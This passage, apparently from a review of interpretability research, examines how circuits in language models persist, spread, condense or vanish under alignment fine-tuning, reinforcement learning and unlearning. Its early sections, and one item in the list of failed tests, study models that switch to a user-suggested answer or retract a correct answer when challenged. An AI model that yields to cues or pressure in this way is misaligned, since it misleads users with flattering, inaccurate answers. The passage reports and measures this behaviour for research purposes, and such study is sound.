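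In chat format, the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B followed the cue rose from 0% before alignment to 47.5% after it, but in plain text it fell from 75% to 58%. The chat comparison can make it look as though alignment creates the behaviour because the pretrained model can rarely answer a question in that format, which leaves few correct answers for the cue to change.

A small amount of training makes the heads active in that format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama model on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. The fine-tuned model chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of prompts, compared with 80% for a model trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads from Meta's aligned model reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Fine-tuning on 200 code examples had nearly the same effect on behaviour,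 but the eight heads reversed only 37% to 58% of the resulting flips.

The best evidence that the heads existed before alignment comes from the pretrained model. Adding eight ordinary dialogue turns to the start of the prompt raised its rate from 22% to 69%. Patching three readers and three writers reversed 53% of the resulting flips, almost entirely through the writers, while patching random heads reversed 2% on average. No weights had changed, so alignment training cannot have built the part of the mechanism that those heads carry. The effect also depended on the dialogue format. On matched questions, the turns caused flips 46% of the time, while the same texts without chat roles caused none. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

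#### Swapping attention between checkpoints

The two main training pipelines in the study, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, end with direct preference optimisation (DPO) followed by reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses, while reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. Susceptibility, the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the cued option, was higher after reinforcement learning than after DPO in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant. The one test without an increase was on a 70-billion-parameter model. Its weights changed 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of scale.

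To find out where this increase comes from, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the lowest layer with a reader. Everything else used the checkpoint's own weights. They measured

M = (susceptibility after the swap − own susceptibility) / (other checkpoint's susceptibility − own susceptibility)

If one checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the other 0.36, and the swap raises the first to 0.34, M is 0.67. For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions in Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. The swap therefore shifted susceptibility by 61% to 73% of the change that came with reinforcement learning.

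Gupta and colleagues' first test did not meet their criterion that the middle layers move more than twice as much as the strongest control set. Random sets of Tulu layers that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74%. Layer 17 contains the main writer head, and swapping it alone moved 64% to 68%. For each pipeline, they then drew 20 new random sets that excluded the circuit's layers, and all of these moved less than 30% in both directions. This supports the claim that the effect is concentrated in the circuit's region, though they found that layer 17 mattered using the same questions.

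They list 13 rules, set in advance, that the results failed to meet. Several concern the account of the circuit:

- Increasing or decreasing only the readers' attention to the cue moved 36% to 37% of the difference in OLMo and none in Tulu.
- On kinds of cue not used to find the heads, one random control in Tulu moved 47%, above the 30% limit.
- When a user challenged a correct answer in a second message, patching the circuit reversed 44% of Llama's retractions, short of the required 50%. It reversed 75% of Gemma's.

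The circuit also matters less outside multiple choice. On open questions, patching it reversed 16% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama, while patching random heads reversed up to 7% and 5%, respectively.

These results are better evidence for a stable set of heads than for a stable circuit in the full sense. Gupta and colleagues did not trace the edges at each stage, and the failed reader tests leave each head's role uncertain. The clearest changes were in when the model uses these heads and how strongly it responds to the cue.

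### When reinforcement learning spreads activity

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can involve more of the network. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters before and after such training. They used gradients to estimate each edge's importance on mathematics problems that both models in a pair solved correctly.

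In the three pairs trained with online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for answers it has just generated, edge scores were mostly larger and more evenly spread. In one DeepSeek model, an entropy-based measure of spread rose from 0.26 to 0.41, and kurtosis, which is high when a few edges dominate, fell from 311 to 189. These figures depend on how much of each answer is scored. With the shortest excerpts, entropy fell and kurtosis rose in the Mistral model.

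The pair trained with DPO showed weaker or inconsistent changes. But it was the only such pair and came from a different model family, so the training method may not be the cause. The study also measured importance with every edge intact and did not isolate a faithful circuit. More evenly spread importance scores could mean that a new mechanism has appeared, that more components now support an old one, as in entity tracking, or that more of the network contributes to producing any text.

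### When an earlier circuit is a poor guide

A common use of circuits is to decide which parts of a model to fine-tune. The researcher finds the parts that matter for a task, freezes the rest and trains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether a circuit found before training is still a good guide once training is under way. They tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with two measures:

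Circuit Distance = sum over edges of |effect before training − effect now|

Circuit Stability = average rank correlation between edge effects on two random subsets of the data, at one checkpoint

Edges changed substantially even on tasks the models had already mastered. Circuit Distance was larger for attention than for MLP blocks, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that skills shift more readily than stored knowledge. But attention also had lower stability, meaning its scores varied more between samples at a single checkpoint, so noise may account for some of the greater distance. Stability and Circuit Distance have different units, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Calculating Circuit Distance between two samples at the same checkpoint would give a proper baseline.

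The practical test involved training only 800 weight matrices from the original circuit on arithmetic, with the others frozen. Accuracy was better than when training the whole model, but no better than when training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP weights. Choosing matrices using the circuit found after full training worked better, although in practice nobody has that circuit beforehand. Larger original circuits also outperformed random selections, perhaps because they included more of the parts needed for training.

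Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit. They first train very lightly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, and measure how each part's importance begins to change. They then extrapolate:

predicted effect = current effect + distance × average of the rates of change at the start and at the estimated end

With a current effect of 0.10, rates of 0.03 and 0.01, and a distance of 4, the prediction is 0.18. The method reportedly guides fine-tuning of Mistral-7B better than existing ways of choosing parameters. The researcher has to guess the distance, so the method averages the predictions for several distances.

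A circuit can correctly describe a model before fine-tuning even if it isn't useful for guiding the fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues' editing experiments raised the same issue about causal tracing.

### Training a behaviour into a smaller circuit

Fine-tuning can also change a circuit deliberately while keeping the behaviour. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, did this for four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The method repeats these steps:

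1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG and close the lowest 30%, so that they carry signals from the corrupted prompt.
2. Train a small set of added weights until the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output as closely as possible.
3. Accept the cut if task accuracy falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text, a measure of prediction error, rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

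The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, and smaller in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The same procedure without training gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so better searching does not explain the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by a search roughly halved circuit size. It also made edge scores more concentrated in 23 of 32 cases, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for reinforcement learning. Further training therefore does not always change circuits in the same way.

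Nineteen of the condensed circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset (8,192 at most). Eleven of the 19 contained no smaller faithful circuit. Seven had only one to three unnecessary edges, and the last, with 12 edges, contained a faithful circuit of 3. These tests settle whether the 19 circuits are minimal, which was impossible for the original IOI circuit, but the results apply only to the adapted models.

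#### How much of the original circuit remains

The circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. This overlap is weaker evidence of continuity than it appears, because the method used EAP-IG to choose which edges to remove, so edges that ranked low in the original model were likely to be removed early.

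Tests of what the parts do are more convincing. In GPT-2 small, the condensed IOI circuit had 24 heads. Seventeen of these belong to the published circuit, including all three name movers, but it lacked three of the eight backup name movers. Senthil Kumar then changed the signal that steers attention away from the repeated name and checked whether the answer flipped as the published account predicts. The answer flipped in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 74% in a matched circuit from the original model, 65% in the full original model and 3% in a random set of the same size.

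Condensation also affected only the chosen behaviour. Training that targeted IOI made it a median of 16 times easier to localise across models and seeds, while circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size. Pruning was essential, since training to match the original outputs with every edge open barely changed the concentration of edge scores.

Training can remove redundant routes from a circuit and leave the answers much the same, so the behaviour does not determine the circuit's size. A criterion that required identical edges would reject the original IOI circuit after condensation, even though part of its division of labour survives. Any claim of stability has to specify the kind of training and which aspect of the circuit should persist.

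### Training the behaviour away

Persistence cannot be a strict requirement, because training can destroy a real mechanism. It is also not sufficient, because parts shared by all tasks may survive almost any fine-tuning. The random sets of heads in the experiments above help to rule out this possibility, because they presumably survived training as well as the circuit did but did not reproduce or reverse the behaviour.

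The philosopher of science Carl Craver suggested a stricter standard for mechanisms in general, called mutual manipulability. Under this standard, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour also changes the part. A neuroscientist, for example, might damage a brain region and observe a loss of memory, then give a person a memory task and observe activity in the region. In neural networks, ablation tests the first condition. Researchers could test the second by training the behaviour away and checking whether the circuit changes.

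An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close. They trained Mistral-7B to lose either its knowledge of hazardous biology or its ability to continue repeated patterns (induction), while trying to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. These are the results when all weights could change:

| Behaviour removed | Accuracy left on it | OpenBookQA accuracy | Circuit Distance, attention | Circuit Distance, MLP |
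|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 31.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Induction | 12.7% | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 |

Both circuits changed, as the reverse test predicts. But the table includes no distance for a behaviour that the training left intact, so the circuits for behaviours that were not lost may have changed too. After the induction training, the model's score on OpenBookQA was also not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the training may have damaged the model more widely.

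Once fine-tuning has removed a behaviour, a new search cannot find a mechanism that produces it. The result would probably overlap little with the old circuit, even if every original head still worked exactly as before. It would be better to test the original parts directly, by checking whether they still respond to the same signals and by copying their old weights back into the fine-tuned model. Random parts of the same size, and the circuit for a behaviour that survived, would serve as controls.

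If the old weights restored the behaviour and random ones did not, that would be good evidence that training had removed it by changing the circuit. A failure would be harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which DPO bypassed an ability without removing it. The behaviour then disappears while its circuit stays intact, so a genuine circuit would fail the reverse test. A researcher would have to find and disable the bypass to see whether the behaviour returns.
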